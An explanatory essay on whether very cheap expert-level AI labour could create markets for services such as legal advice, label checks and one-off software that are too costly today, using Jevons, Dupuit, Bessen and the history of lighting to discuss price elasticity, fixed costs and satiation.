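# Could cheap expert-level AI labour open new markets for services that are too expensive today?

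## What does it mean to say that cheap AI expertise could open new markets?

Expert-level AI labour means artificial intelligence (AI) systems doing work that would otherwise need a trained professional, such as reading a contract or a medical scan, at a quality buyers accept. Economists, investors and software executives disagree about what will happen when such work becomes very cheap. AI may mostly take over what professionals already do, or people may start to buy services that used to be too expensive for them.

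A service exists only where someone will pay what it costs to provide. In law, medicine, accounting and software, trained people's time makes up a large part of that cost, which AI is lowering. The argument for new markets is that some services that would lose money today should therefore become profitable, and some people who now go without them should start buying them.

One common example is medical scanning. If nobody had to pay a specialist to read the images, a healthy person might have a body scan every year instead of one scan after a symptom appears. Another common example is personal advice, such as a lawyer's help with a dispute over a $400 deposit, or a full hour with a doctor to discuss a question about sleep. The argument is stronger for advice than for scans. Suppose a $500 consultation consists of $450 for professional time and $50 for other costs, while a $500 scan consists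 of $50 for reading the images and $450 for the machine, staff and building. Free expertise would lower the price of the consultation to $50, but the price of the scan only to $450.

By December 2026 the strongest AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also review contracts and work through difficult diagnostic cases, though their worst work can be much poorer than their best suggests. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, puts the fall in the price of tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI companies measure and bill use, at thirteenfold in a year. The cost of a finished task depends on more than the token price. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, point out that one task may take many queries of different lengths and that a person often has to take part, so the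 cost includes both AI and human time.

### How buyers respond to a lower price

In a hypothetical city, lawyers charge $300 to read an apartment lease and sell 200 readings a year, each to a different tenant. Another tenant would pay at most $60, so she signs without advice. That $60 is her reservation price, the most a buyer would pay for a particular use of a service. Her reservation price varies by use, and might be $500 for a house contract but $5 for a gym membership.

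Now an AI service offers to read leases for $30, and sales rise to 1,200 a year. The extra 1,000 readings were latent demand, meaning services that people don't use now but would if they cost less or took less trouble to get. The definition includes trouble because a tenant who could afford a lawyer may still be unwilling to lose a morning's work to see one.

Of those 1,000 readings, 200 go to the old customers, who now have their renewals read as well. Economists call this increased use by existing customers the intensive margin. The other 800 go to tenants who had never paid anyone to read a lease. They are part of the extensive margin, which covers both new users and new kinds of use. Narayanan and Pace give the example of electricity, which was first used for lighting. Its later uses became much larger than lighting, but many took years to emerge. The case for new markets depends mainly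 on the extensive margin, so a similar delay would make it hard to test, and a weak response in the first few years does not refute it.

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. If a 1% price cut brings 2% more sales, the elasticity is 2. These percentage changes compound over a large fall in price. If the elasticity is a constant *e* and the price drops to a fraction *f* of its old level, the quantity grows by a factor of *f*^(−*e*) and total spending changes by a factor of *f*^(1−*e*). In the lease example, *f* is one tenth and the number of readings grows sixfold, so the elasticity is about 0.78. Tenants' total spending falls by 40%, from $60,000 a year to $36,000.

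An elasticity below one is easily mistaken for a market that barely responds. It means only that spending falls. When a price drops to a hundredth of its old level, use can grow enormously on either side of that line:

| Elasticity | Use, compared with before | Total spending, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | one tenth |
| 0.8 | about 40 times | about two fifths |
| 1 | 100 times | the same |
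| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times |

Whether total spending rises along with use matters a great deal to a company that has borrowed to build data centres, but not to a patient who gets advice for the first time. In AI, use has grown much faster than spending. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, while prices have fallen almost as fast. The elasticity of demand may well shrink as a service gets cheaper and buyers approach the point where they want no more.

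### Jevons and coal

Nearly everyone who argues that cheap AI expertise could open new markets appeals to *The Coal Question*, an 1865 book by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In the 1860s many people in Britain hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the country's coal last longer. Jevons called that hope "a confusion of ideas" and argued that using fuel more efficiently would increase the amount burned.

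Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one consumes. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, buyers want more of it, and the additional furnaces can eventually burn more coal than the old ones saved. Jevons reported that in Scotland, coal per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former level while total coal consumption rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. It is less clear how much of that growth came from the fuel savings. A passage Jevons quotes on the iron trade credits the cheaper process only "in some part".

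The Jevons paradox occurs when people use a resource more efficiently and their total use of it rises. This requires a price elasticity of demand above one. Suppose coal is the only cost of pumping water, and engines become twice as efficient. Each gallon now takes half the coal and costs half as much, so coal consumption rises only if customers pump more than twice as much water. If fuel is only one of several costs, the price falls by less than half, and demand has to respond even more strongly to the price change for coal consumption to rise.

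Two less famous parts of the same chapter bear more directly on services that nobody sells. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it never came into common use. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." Later engineers made a market for steam power possible by building more efficient engines. Jevons also left household heating out of his argument. He expected that coal saved at home, where people burned about a third of the total, would mostly stay in the ground for later generations. He didn't explain why, but a room needs only so much heat. Cheaper expertise may likewise create markets for some services, while demand for others may grow little because people need only so much of them.

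### Who makes the case today

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the business software company Box, made a very broad version of the argument in December 2025. In *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, he predicts that most AI use will go to "things we don't even do today as workers", such as software projects, contract reviews, medical research and marketing campaigns that would not otherwise have happened. His main example is a ten-person services firm with no software of its own. Building an application and keeping it secure would have taken several people, so the firm never started. Now one employee can build a prototype in a few days and find out whether it is useful. Levie thinks managers focus too much on the return on an investment and too little on how far AI can reduce the investment itself.

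He expects demand to rise "10X or 100X" in many areas of work. That is a guess, and it doesn't imply a particular elasticity because he doesn't say how far prices would fall. His historical evidence is better. Manufacturers sold mainframe computers in the hundreds, smaller and cheaper minicomputers in the tens of thousands, and personal computers in the millions. This shows that cheaper computing found buyers whom nobody had served, but not that a ten-person firm wants a hundred times as many contracts reviewed.

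In *The Jevons Employment Effect From AI* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, argues that cheaper legal, consulting and financial services will enlarge their markets, so that both the number of firms and the number of workers will grow. He writes, "Cheaper inputs don't shrink industries". His chart of an expanding market is labelled "Illustration" and contains no measurements. His other two charts show falling unemployment among young workers and a record number of new businesses, but neither measures how much legal or financial advice customers buy. In *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, Angelo (2026) asks Slok whether cheap professional work reaches people who were going without, or whether most of them were already customers, so that the same work now takes fewer staff.

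Gautam Mukunda uses the economists' term "missing markets" for transactions that never happen because professional help is too expensive. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, he argues that AI's largest economic effect will come from work that is "too low-end to be worth" the time of lawyers and other professionals. He notes that nearly 50 million Americans go to court each year without a lawyer. Clients can hire a lawyer for $2,000 an hour or for $100 an hour, but nobody offers one for $10. Accountants charge $150 to $400 an hour, and for many small businesses the bill would cancel out whatever the accountant saved them.

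He also argues that buyers accept lower quality from a cheap service than from an expensive one, so AI could fill these gaps without matching a good lawyer. For most unmet needs, he writes, the choice is "between AI and nothing". That is a strong reply to anyone who compares a chatbot with a partner in a law firm, but it oversimplifies the alternatives a little. People without a lawyer ask relatives, search the web, copy a form or drop the matter, and confident bad advice can leave them worse off than any of these.

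### Four claims that can come apart

The safest claim in this debate is that people and companies will produce more programs, songs and legal letters when these cost almost nothing to make. Researchers can test this by counting software releases, music uploads, articles and court filings, and these counts will very likely rise.

Whether anyone uses the extra output is a separate question. For software and media, counts of downloads, plays and readers help answer it. In medicine and law, there must also be evidence that people who took the advice would otherwise have gone without. Growth in the use of AI alone does not show this, because AI can also grow by taking over work that people already did. Narayanan and Pace suspect that executives sometimes conflate these two kinds of growth. They write that when AI companies invoke Jevons to justify vast investments, the appeal "could be viewed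 as a sleight-of-hand", a more agreeable way to hint at replacing a good deal of human labour.

Using a service more can also leave people no better off. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in Lawfare in February 2026, say that when legal documents became digital, litigants used the greater volume of documents to put heavier burdens on their opponents in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, rather than simply saving money. If both sides in a lawsuit get an AI lawyer, each may file more and neither may gain. Newport, in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, makes a similar complaint about email and the messaging service Slack, which brought office workers unexpected problems.

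Only outcomes such as health, money, time saved and cases fairly decided can show whether people benefit. Mukunda cites two experiments that measured outcomes. In a randomized trial with 432 small businesses in Mexico, subsidized consulting raised employment by 50%, and the gain lasted five years. In India, consultants raised productivity in textile factories by 17%. These are good evidence that firms can lack useful advice. But the consultants were human, and we can learn little from a subsidized price about what a firm would pay without the subsidy.

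The claim that people will have more paid work requires the largest growth in demand. Jevons believed that machines usually increased employment in the end, and he thought seamstresses had often gained from the sewing machine. The arithmetic is the same for hours of human labour as for coal. If AI does nine tenths of a lawyer's work on each case, the number of cases has to grow more than tenfold before lawyers work more hours in total. This claim has to be tested against employment and wage records rather than an industry's growth. Angelo notes that accounting software wiped out many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting business as a whole expanded.

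## When does a service that nobody sells become worth selling?

The elasticity formula multiplies present sales, so it always gives zero for a service that has none. Such a service can pay for itself only if buyers would together pay enough to cover its fixed and unit costs. The fixed cost, *F*, is what a seller must spend before serving anyone, for instance on learning a body of rules or building a tool. The unit cost, *c*, is the cost of serving each customer. If *N* customers would each pay up to *v*, then *N* × *v* must be at least *F* + *N* × *c*, so the service needs at least *F* / (*v* − *c*) customers.

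Suppose 200 small cheese makers export to Japan, and each would pay up to $500 a year for a specialist to check its labels against Japanese rules. Together they would pay $100,000. A human specialist costs $150 an hour. She needs 800 hours a year to follow the rules and keep her checklists current, which comes to $120,000, and two hours for each customer, which comes to $300. Nobody offers the service, because serving all 200 would cost $180,000. Now let AI cut either cost, or both, by nine tenths:

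| What AI makes cheaper | Fixed cost | Cost per customer | Cost of serving all 200 | Customers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $120,000 | $300 | $180,000 | 600 |
| The checks | $120,000 | $30 | $126,000 | 256 |
| The preparation | $12,000 | $300 | $72,000 | 60 |
| Both | $12,000 | $30 | $18,000 | 26 |

Cheaper preparation opens the market, even if a human still does every check at the full hourly rate. Free checks alone would not open it, because the preparation by itself costs more than the cheese makers would pay in total.

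If each cheese maker would pay only $250, however, a check that costs $300 to carry out would lose money on every customer, so the market would need both cheaper preparation and cheaper working hours. For a tenant who would pay $60 to have her lease read, the main obstacle is the cost of the lawyer's time, because the cost of learning a city's rental law can be spread over thousands of tenants. As a rough rule, services for the general public need cheaper working hours, while services for a narrow trade need cheaper preparation.

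### What buyers would pay and what a seller can collect

Jules Dupuit, a French engineer in charge of roads, bridges and canals, asked how a government can tell whether a bridge is worth building in *On the measurement of the utility of public works* (1844). He imagined a free footbridge that people cross 2,080,000 times a year. A toll of one centime would stop 330,000 of those crossings, a toll of two centimes another 294,000, and so on up to 15 centimes, when nobody would cross. He multiplied each group of lost crossings by the toll that stops it and added up the results. The bridge is worth 102,000 francs a year, which is the sum of the reservation prices for all the crossings.

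The owner of the bridge can't collect that much. At five centimes, the toll brings in 38,500 francs. The people who still cross value their crossings at 27,500 francs more than they pay, and the remaining 36,000 francs of value is lost because the toll deters other crossings. On Dupuit's figures, no single toll raises more than 38,720 francs. A bridge that cost 60,000 francs a year would therefore be well worth having, but it would bankrupt a private builder who charged everyone the same toll.

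So the condition at the start of this section is necessary for a private seller but may not be sufficient, because it assumes the seller can collect every customer's full reservation price. If the cheese makers' reservation prices were spread evenly from nothing to $1,000, they would still total about $100,000, but a seller who charged everybody the same price could collect at most about $50,000. Cheaper preparation would open the market in this case too, though by a smaller margin.

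Sellers try to close the gap by charging some buyers more than others. Dupuit describes merchants who draw several grades of a product from the same barrel and sell them at very different prices. The economist Paul Romer found a limit to this in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions* (1994). The buyers in his model are competing firms. Once all of them use a new machine, competition passes part of the gain on to workers as higher wages, and the firms have no surplus for the seller to take. A supplier of AI services to small businesses could run into the same problem.

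Dupuit's measure reflects what people can pay rather than what they need, as he admitted. Political economy, he wrote, "only bakes bread for those who can buy it". A tenant facing eviction may need advice badly but have only $20 to spend on it. Cheap AI could make her a customer, but at any price above $20 her need adds nothing to the seller's revenue.

### Why a count of savings misses new services

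Adding up what a new technology saves on things people already buy is a common way to value it, but this leaves out the value of new purchases. Dupuit showed this with the example of a town that buys 10,000 tons of stone a year at 20 francs a ton. A canal lowers the price to 15 francs, and the town now buys 30,000 tons, some of it to pave streets that had no paving before. The town saves 50,000 francs on the original 10,000 tons. The other 20,000 tons are worth up to five francs a ton more to their buyers than the new price. Dupuit puts the average at 2.30 francs, or 46,000 francs in all, so counting only the savings misses nearly half the benefit. Nobody was buying an entirely new service before, so the savings are zero however much the service is worth.

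Some of Dupuit's contemporaries made the opposite mistake and valued all the new use at the old cost. Slate carried to a village by mule might cost 1,000 francs per thousand, while slate carried by canal costs 20. Dupuit argued that the canal was worth less than the 980 francs saved per thousand slates, because a tax of ten francs might send half the buyers back to tile. Valuing an hour of free AI legal advice at a lawyer's $300 repeats this mistake, because most people with a small question would never have paid $300 to have it answered.

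*Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) quotes a 1940 proposal by the British economist John Hicks that avoids both errors. He suggested that statisticians treat a missing good as if it had been on sale at a price just high enough that nobody bought it. When the good arrives, they count a fall from that price to the actual one. For the cheese makers, the price of the label check would fall from slightly over $500 to whatever the first seller charges.

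Nobody can observe the price at which a new good would have no buyers, so economists estimate it from how sales respond to prices after the good appears. *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) did this for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989 alongside its existing Cheerios. The estimate was about twice the actual price. Hausman concluded that official statisticians, by ignoring the value of new brands, may have overstated the price index for cereal by 20 to 25%, a large effect for a market already full of close substitutes.

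Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the method. Diewert and Feenstra tried two methods on frozen juice sales from one grocery store, and one produced gains about six times as large as the other. The larger figure came from assuming that buyers substitute between products at a constant rate, which implies that some juice would sell no matter how high the price. Those estimates drew on detailed sales records, which don't exist for services that have never been on sale, so a forecast of what people will gain from such services needs very wide margins of error.

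Romer extended the argument to a whole economy. If introducing a good cost nothing, he reasoned, every valuable good would already be in use everywhere. But many goods and services are unavailable at any price in much of the world, which suggests that fixed costs keep them out. He modelled a developing country that imports many kinds of specialised equipment and assumed that each foreign supplier must pay a fixed cost to enter. In this model, a 10% tariff lowers national income by 1% if it surprises suppliers who have already entered, but by 19.81% if suppliers expect it, because some then never enter.

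Most of the second loss comes from equipment that never arrives, and Romer warns that such a loss "leaves no trace of what might have been". He presents the calculation as an example rather than a general proof, and says he assumed too strong a response to price, which exaggerates both figures. By the same reasoning, though, if AI lowers the cost of introducing services, the gain could be much larger than the savings on services people already buy. But Romer thought that perhaps the great majority of possible new goods would not be worth introducing.

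### The last mile

AI has fixed costs of its own. *The last mile problem in AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington policy institute, calls the work of adapting a general system to a particular job the "last mile". It summarises the cost model from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which covers computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.

The researchers searched a US government database of job tasks and found 414 that computer vision could take over. They surveyed people who do these tasks to learn how accurate a system would have to be. They estimated the cost of reaching that accuracy using scaling laws, which relate a system's accuracy to the data and computing power that go into it. Then they compared this cost with the wages employers pay for the task. For example, a small bakery has five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year and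 spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers.

About 80% of the vision tasks were technically possible to automate, but automation made economic sense for only 23% of them, weighted by wages. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if suppliers sold each system across a whole industry at competitive prices, the share worth automating would rise to 88%, excluding selling and administrative costs. Falling costs raise the share more slowly, because each equal increase requires costs to fall by another large multiple.

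This is good evidence that the fixed cost of adaptation can keep AI out of small markets, but much weaker evidence about how many new services AI could create. The model counts only the wages that firms already pay as a benefit, so it leaves out, for example, a bakery that has never inspected its flour. It also requires the AI system to be as accurate as the worker it replaces, while a customer who now has no inspection might accept lower accuracy.

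The estimates also assume that engineers must train a vision system for each job. A general model in 2026 can check a photograph of flour against a written description of what to reject, often with no extra training. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) still treats training or fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) as a fixed cost for each task, and it also tests its theory on computer vision. It therefore doesn't establish how much a ready-made general model would save.

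For jobs that a written instruction can define, the last mile has very probably become shorter, and 23% is likely too low today. Someone still has to gather the records, connect the system to the business and find out how often it is wrong. The Brookings researchers expect the cost of data or staff to become the bottleneck if it falls more slowly than the cost of computing. An AI system might read the Japanese labelling rules in minutes, but if a specialist needs 700 hours a year to confirm that its checklist is right, her time costs $105,000 and the cheese makers still go without the service.

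### Proposals for markets that do not exist yet

*AI-driven growth*, a December 2024 World Economic Forum essay by a Google employee, argues that the world is full of "latent markets", where there is demand without supply or supply without demand. Its main example is Uber. People wanted rides and drivers had cars, but a stranded passenger had no practical way to make an instant agreement with a stranger. Phones, digital maps, online payments and reviews together made such agreements practical, which cheap expertise alone would not have done. Lending is another, more relevant example. Lenders in dozens of developing countries now use mobile phone records to predict who will repay, and make small loans to millions of people.

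According to the essay, the gains depend on sound policy. A larger difficulty is that its examples are all markets that did form, so a reader can't use them to estimate how likely the next one is to form. New products often fail, even in an industry that launches them constantly. Hausman reports that cereal makers introduced roughly 190 brands between 1980 and 1992 and had already dropped more than 95 of them.

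One-off software is a more specific candidate. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that programs for individual, situational or temporary needs used to cost more to develop than they were worth, and that AI agents now make them worthwhile. Here the entry condition applies to a single customer. Someone who builds a program for her own use doesn't have to advertise it or support other users, so it only has to be worth more to her than the AI bill and her own time.

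Schieferdecker adds that cheap code brings later costs, because people must review, connect and maintain more of it. She cites a study of 304,362 changes that AI tools made to software projects, which found 484,606 problems. About a quarter of those the researchers tracked were still there in the latest version they examined. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", meaning signs of poor structure rather than outright failures. These matter less in a program that its owner will soon throw away, so one-off software may suffer least from them. Running costs matter too, because an ordinary program costs almost nothing to run again, whereas one that calls an AI model incurs a charge every time. Schieferdecker considers it an open empirical question whether demand for software will grow by more than its cost falls.

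*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) makes a similar proposal about routine checking. It starts from Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI sells for quick decisions inside other software, such as scoring a document or flagging a payment. Hill treats the company's cost figures as a prompt for research rather than as evidence. He hypothesises that organisations will use much more machine evaluation (automatic assessment against a set criterion) if its cost and delay fall far enough, there is substantial latent demand for it, and the other costs of using it don't dominate. A firm that now checks a tenth of its transactions might check them all, and one that judges proposals on three criteria might use twenty.

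He also says this would fail if extra checks are worth little, the law limits automation, or managers don't trust the results. Like Narayanan and Pace, he counts the work around the model as part of the cost. In his case, that work is preparing evidence, setting criteria and handling exceptions. Suppose a machine check costs one cent and flags 2% of transactions, and each flagged case takes $10 of a person's time to review. The average cost per transaction is then 21 cents, of which 20 go on human review. Making the model free would lower the total by less than 5%.

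Additional machine checks may also be less useful than a firm expects. Hill cites an experiment in which nine leading AI models judged the same material, and their errors overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent opinions. If a firm pays for nine checks on every invoice, several of them may make the same mistake. A firm with few errors to find could sensibly go on sampling one invoice in ten.

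## How much does use grow as the price falls, and when does it stop?

In the early nineteenth century a typical American adult owned one set of clothes, according to James Bessen of Boston University School of Law. Machines then made cloth far cheaper, and people bought more of it. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and they bought little extra cloth when prices fell further. Economists call this satiation, the point at which a lower price brings little or no further use.

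Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains both the boom and the slowdown with one model. He built it to work out when automation adds or removes jobs in an industry, but it also helps estimate how far use of a cheap expert service could grow.

### A list of uses, each with its own reservation price

Like Dupuit, Bessen starts from the different values people place on different uses of the same good. Imagine a list of every possible use of a service by every possible buyer, with a reservation price beside each. Let *F*(*p*) be the share of uses on the list with a reservation price below *p*. People buy the service for all the other uses, so the share they buy at price *p* is

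*D*(*p*) = 1 − *F*(*p*)

Now suppose the seller cuts the price by 1%. The new sales come from uses with reservation prices between 0.99*p* and *p*, a gap of 0.01 × *p* dollars. If *f*(*p*) is the density of uses at that point, meaning the share of the list per dollar of price, the cut adds about 0.01 × *p* × *f*(*p*) to sales. Dividing this by existing sales, and then by the 1% cut, gives the price elasticity of demand:

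elasticity = *p* × *f*(*p*) / (1 − *F*(*p*))

The formula shows why elasticity tends to be high when a service is expensive. A 1% cut takes $10 off a $1,000 price but only five cents off a $5 price, so it covers a much wider range of reservation prices when the price is high. Fewer people also buy at a high price, so a few new buyers increase sales by a large percentage. Both effects weaken as the price falls.

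Elasticity may not fall with the price if each further dollar off the price adds more uses than the last. Bessen proves that it does fall, from above one at high prices to below one at low prices, if reservation prices follow a normal, lognormal, exponential or uniform distribution. For example, if reservation prices are spread evenly between zero and $100, the elasticity is *p* / (100 − *p*), which is 9 at $90, 1 at $50 and one ninth at $10.

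If the values of different uses follow a power law, with a long tail of uses worth enormous sums, elasticity is the same at every price. Falling elasticity is therefore a reasonable assumption about buyers, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed.

### When higher productivity adds jobs

Let *A* be the amount a worker produces in an hour and *w* the hourly wage. If competition keeps the price equal to the cost of labour, then *p* = *w* / *A*. The industry needs *L* = *D*(*p*) / *A* hours of work.

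When productivity, *A*, rises by 1%, the price falls by about 1% and sales rise by a percentage equal to the elasticity. Each sale also takes 1% less work, so the percentage change in total hours is the elasticity minus one. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% gain in productivity raises hours by 0.5%, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it lowers them by 0.5%. An industry that starts with a high price will first gain jobs from rising productivity and later lose them. Faster progress speeds up both phases but doesn't determine which one the industry is in.

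This result depends on several assumptions. Labour savings must reach the buyer as a lower price, which may not happen if one seller dominates the market or if labour is a small part of the cost. People must still do part of each job, because extra demand creates no work for them in an industry where AI does everything. The list of possible uses must not change, and competing products must not become much cheaper. Bessen also measures the price relative to wages, so in the basic model a rise in pay has the same effect as a fall in price.

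### A worked example

Suppose there are 10,000 possible uses for a certain kind of legal advice, each with a reservation price, the most a client would pay for it. These prices are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is $50 and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1.5, so about two thirds of the reservation prices are between $11 and $224. A professional costs $100 an hour, and AI gradually reduces the time she spends on each case from ten hours to three minutes.

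| Price | Professional time per use | Uses bought | Elasticity | Total spending | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 hours | 229 | 1.58 | $229,000 | 2,290 |
| $200 | 2 hours | 1,777 | 0.98 | $355,000 | 3,550 |
| $50 | 30 minutes | 5,000 | 0.53 | $250,000 | 2,500 |
| $5 | 3 minutes | 9,376 | 0.09 | $47,000 | 470 |

When the price falls from $1,000 to $200, use grows almost eightfold. A further fall to $50 nearly triples it, but the tenfold cut from $50 to $5 less than doubles it, because half of the possible uses are already served at $50. Over the whole range, the price falls 200-fold and use grows 41-fold, so spending drops to about a fifth of what it was.

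Spending and hours of work rise and fall together because the price is entirely payment for labour. As the price falls, both grow until it reaches about $214 and then shrink. At that price, buyers have taken up only a sixth of the possible uses.

Customers keep gaining long after that. At $200, the advice is worth about $750,000 more to buyers than they pay for it. At $5, this surplus is about $1.49 million, although the industry's revenue is 87% lower.

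The spread of reservation prices matters as well as the median. If buyers mostly agree about what a service is worth, few buy until the price nears that level, and then many buy at once. If they differ widely, the number of buyers grows more gradually as the price falls.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen tested the model on three American industries in *Automation and Jobs* (2017) and *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*. He measured yards of cloth, tons of steel and vehicles per person, adding imports and subtracting exports. Because long price records were hard to find, he used output per hour of work instead of price. He assumed a lognormal distribution of uses and fitted its median, its spread and the level at which demand stops growing.

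| | Cotton and synthetic cloth | Steel | Cars and trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years fitted | 1820–1995 | 1860–1982 | 1910–2007 |
| Observations | 52 | 35 | 61 |
| Yearly growth in output per hour | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Share of variation the model fits (R²) | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Early elasticity | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Late elasticity | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |

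Bessen calls the elasticities very rough, and the first one for cloth predates his fitted data by ten years. But the elasticities fell so much in all three industries that modest errors would not change the pattern. He could also check whether prices followed labour costs in textiles and steel. Output per hour moved closely with the ratio of wages to prices in both, with correlations of 0.98 in textiles and 0.88 in steel. The main exception was steel after 1974, when energy and materials became more expensive.

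Employment rose and then fell, as the model predicts. Lebergott (1966), in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, counts 72,000 wage earners in American cotton mills in 1840 and 450,000 in 1920, the highest of his once-a-decade figures. His figures for iron and steel peak at 550,000 in 1950. According to Bessen, employment in car making peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles.

These peaks came after elasticity had fallen below one. Bessen's curve for cloth levels off at about 133 yards per person a year, and elasticity falls to one when people buy roughly a quarter of that. His productivity figures imply that Americans reached that level around the middle of the nineteenth century, some 60 or 70 years before mill employment peaked. The population more than quadrupled between 1850 and 1920 and the working week became shorter, so the mills kept hiring even as the hours of mill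 work per American fell. An industry in a growing country can therefore keep adding jobs for decades after elasticity falls below one.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because consumption and productivity both rose for most of the period, and two rising series often match well whether or not one causes the other. In a simpler version of the analysis, Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year and got almost the same predictions for cloth and steel. He took this as a sign that surges in demand had not distorted his results, but it also means that other steady changes, such as the growth of cities, could account for much of the pattern. The historian Robert Zevin attributed the early cotton boom mainly to the growing population of the West, with help from higher incomes, urbanisation, expensive substitutes and cheaper transport. Even so, he guessed that the initial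 elasticity was about 2.5, close to Bessen's estimate.

The effect of rising incomes is harder to separate from that of falling prices. Bessen estimated the two effects separately and found no significant difference between them. For cloth, however, the margin of error is so wide that income could have had no effect, or one twice as strong as price. His better argument is that income changed much less than price. Between 1810 and 2011, output per person in the United States rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold. Income would therefore have needed a much stronger effect, percent for percent, to matter as much as price.

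Trade explains part of the later decline in textile and steel jobs. Bessen stopped his estimates for cloth in 1995 and for steel in 1982 because Americans were buying more clothes and machinery made abroad from foreign cloth and steel, which his measure of demand did not count. He extended the fitted curves to 2011 and attributed 71% of the textile jobs lost since 1950, and 80% of the steel jobs, to productivity rising faster than demand, but only 35% of the textile jobs lost after 1995. Lebergott links the decline in cotton employment between 1930 and 1950 to competition from new nations and new fibres.

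Some of the early growth was also replacement rather than new use. Steel rails replaced iron rails, and by 1883 they were cheaper. American output of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921 as people switched to cars. Bessen argues that these older products improved slowly and soon lost their markets, so they have little effect on his estimates. But they do matter when using those estimates to measure new demand, because some buyers of early steel rails would otherwise have bought iron ones.

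### Cheap light and the uses it created

Lighting has a longer record and helps test the idea of a fixed list of uses. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus (1994) examined how well official statistics capture long-run changes in prices. He chose lighting because the technology changes but the light itself doesn't. A lumen-hour, one unit of brightness for one hour, is the same amount of light from a candle or a bulb. He found that since the early 1800s conventional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Much of the fall in the price of light came from lamps that produced more light from the same energy, so fuel prices alone don't show it.

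Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, combined British records of candles, gas, oil and electricity to estimate the price and use of light over three centuries. All money in the table is in pounds of the year 2000. The last column is the price multiplied by the amount used.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours used per person | Spending on light per person |
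|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | £2,000 | 1,300 | £19 |
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | £9 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | £34 |
| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | £64 |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3.1 million | £56 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13 million | £33 |

The price of light in Britain fell 32-fold during the nineteenth century, and spending per person rose sevenfold. In the twentieth century, spending halved even though use grew about fiftyfold, because the price fell a hundredfold. By 2000 the average person used as much light each day as a 100-watt bulb gives in about four hours.

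Rising incomes contributed to this growth, so Fouquet and Pearson estimated the effects of income and price separately. They put the price elasticity at about 1.2 until the 1840s, rising to 1.7 in the 1860s and falling to about 0.5 by the 1930s. The effect of income was larger for a time. In the 1890s, a 10% rise in income went with roughly a 35% rise in the use of light.

The increase in elasticity between the 1840s and the 1860s doesn't fit Bessen's basic model. If the list of uses had been fixed and followed one of his common distributions, cheaper light should only have lowered the elasticity. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that light had to become good and cheap enough before it could do more than help people finish their chores. Once it was, people could work, study and meet friends after dark, and they came to expect to. On this account, cheap light added new uses to the model's list.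 Bessen accepts that new technology can add uses, but his estimates leave this out.

Something similar could happen with expertise. A person who can ask a lawyer one question a year will save it for a serious dispute. If questions cost almost nothing, she might ask before signing anything, so she would be using legal advice for a new purpose, not just more often. Such a change happened with lighting, but that doesn't mean it will happen with legal advice.

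The lighting estimates also have weaknesses. For the years around 1850 to 1870, the method produced large negative income elasticities, which would mean people bought less light as they grew richer. Fouquet and Pearson couldn't explain these results and left them out. The highest price elasticity comes from the same two decades, so its exact size is unreliable. The figure of 1.2 for the late eighteenth century is also hard to reconcile with the data. Between 1750 and 1800 the price fell by almost half, yet use per person fell slightly. Incomes fell by an eighth over those years, which is too little to explain why use didn't grow, given the elasticities Fouquet and Pearson report. They acknowledge that their elasticities could be artefacts of the method.

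The broad change from one century to the next is more certain, because it shows up without complicated statistics. An earlier study of six continents by Tsao and Waide had proposed that the price and income elasticities of lighting were both close to one. Fouquet and Pearson calculated that, with elasticities of one, British use per person would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually grew about 220-fold and then about 50-fold, so elasticities of one predict too little growth in the nineteenth century and too much in the twentieth.

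Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, found that demand for British energy services in general tended to become more responsive to income and then less so. This makes the pattern in lighting seem less likely to be a coincidence, although the finding concerns income rather than price.

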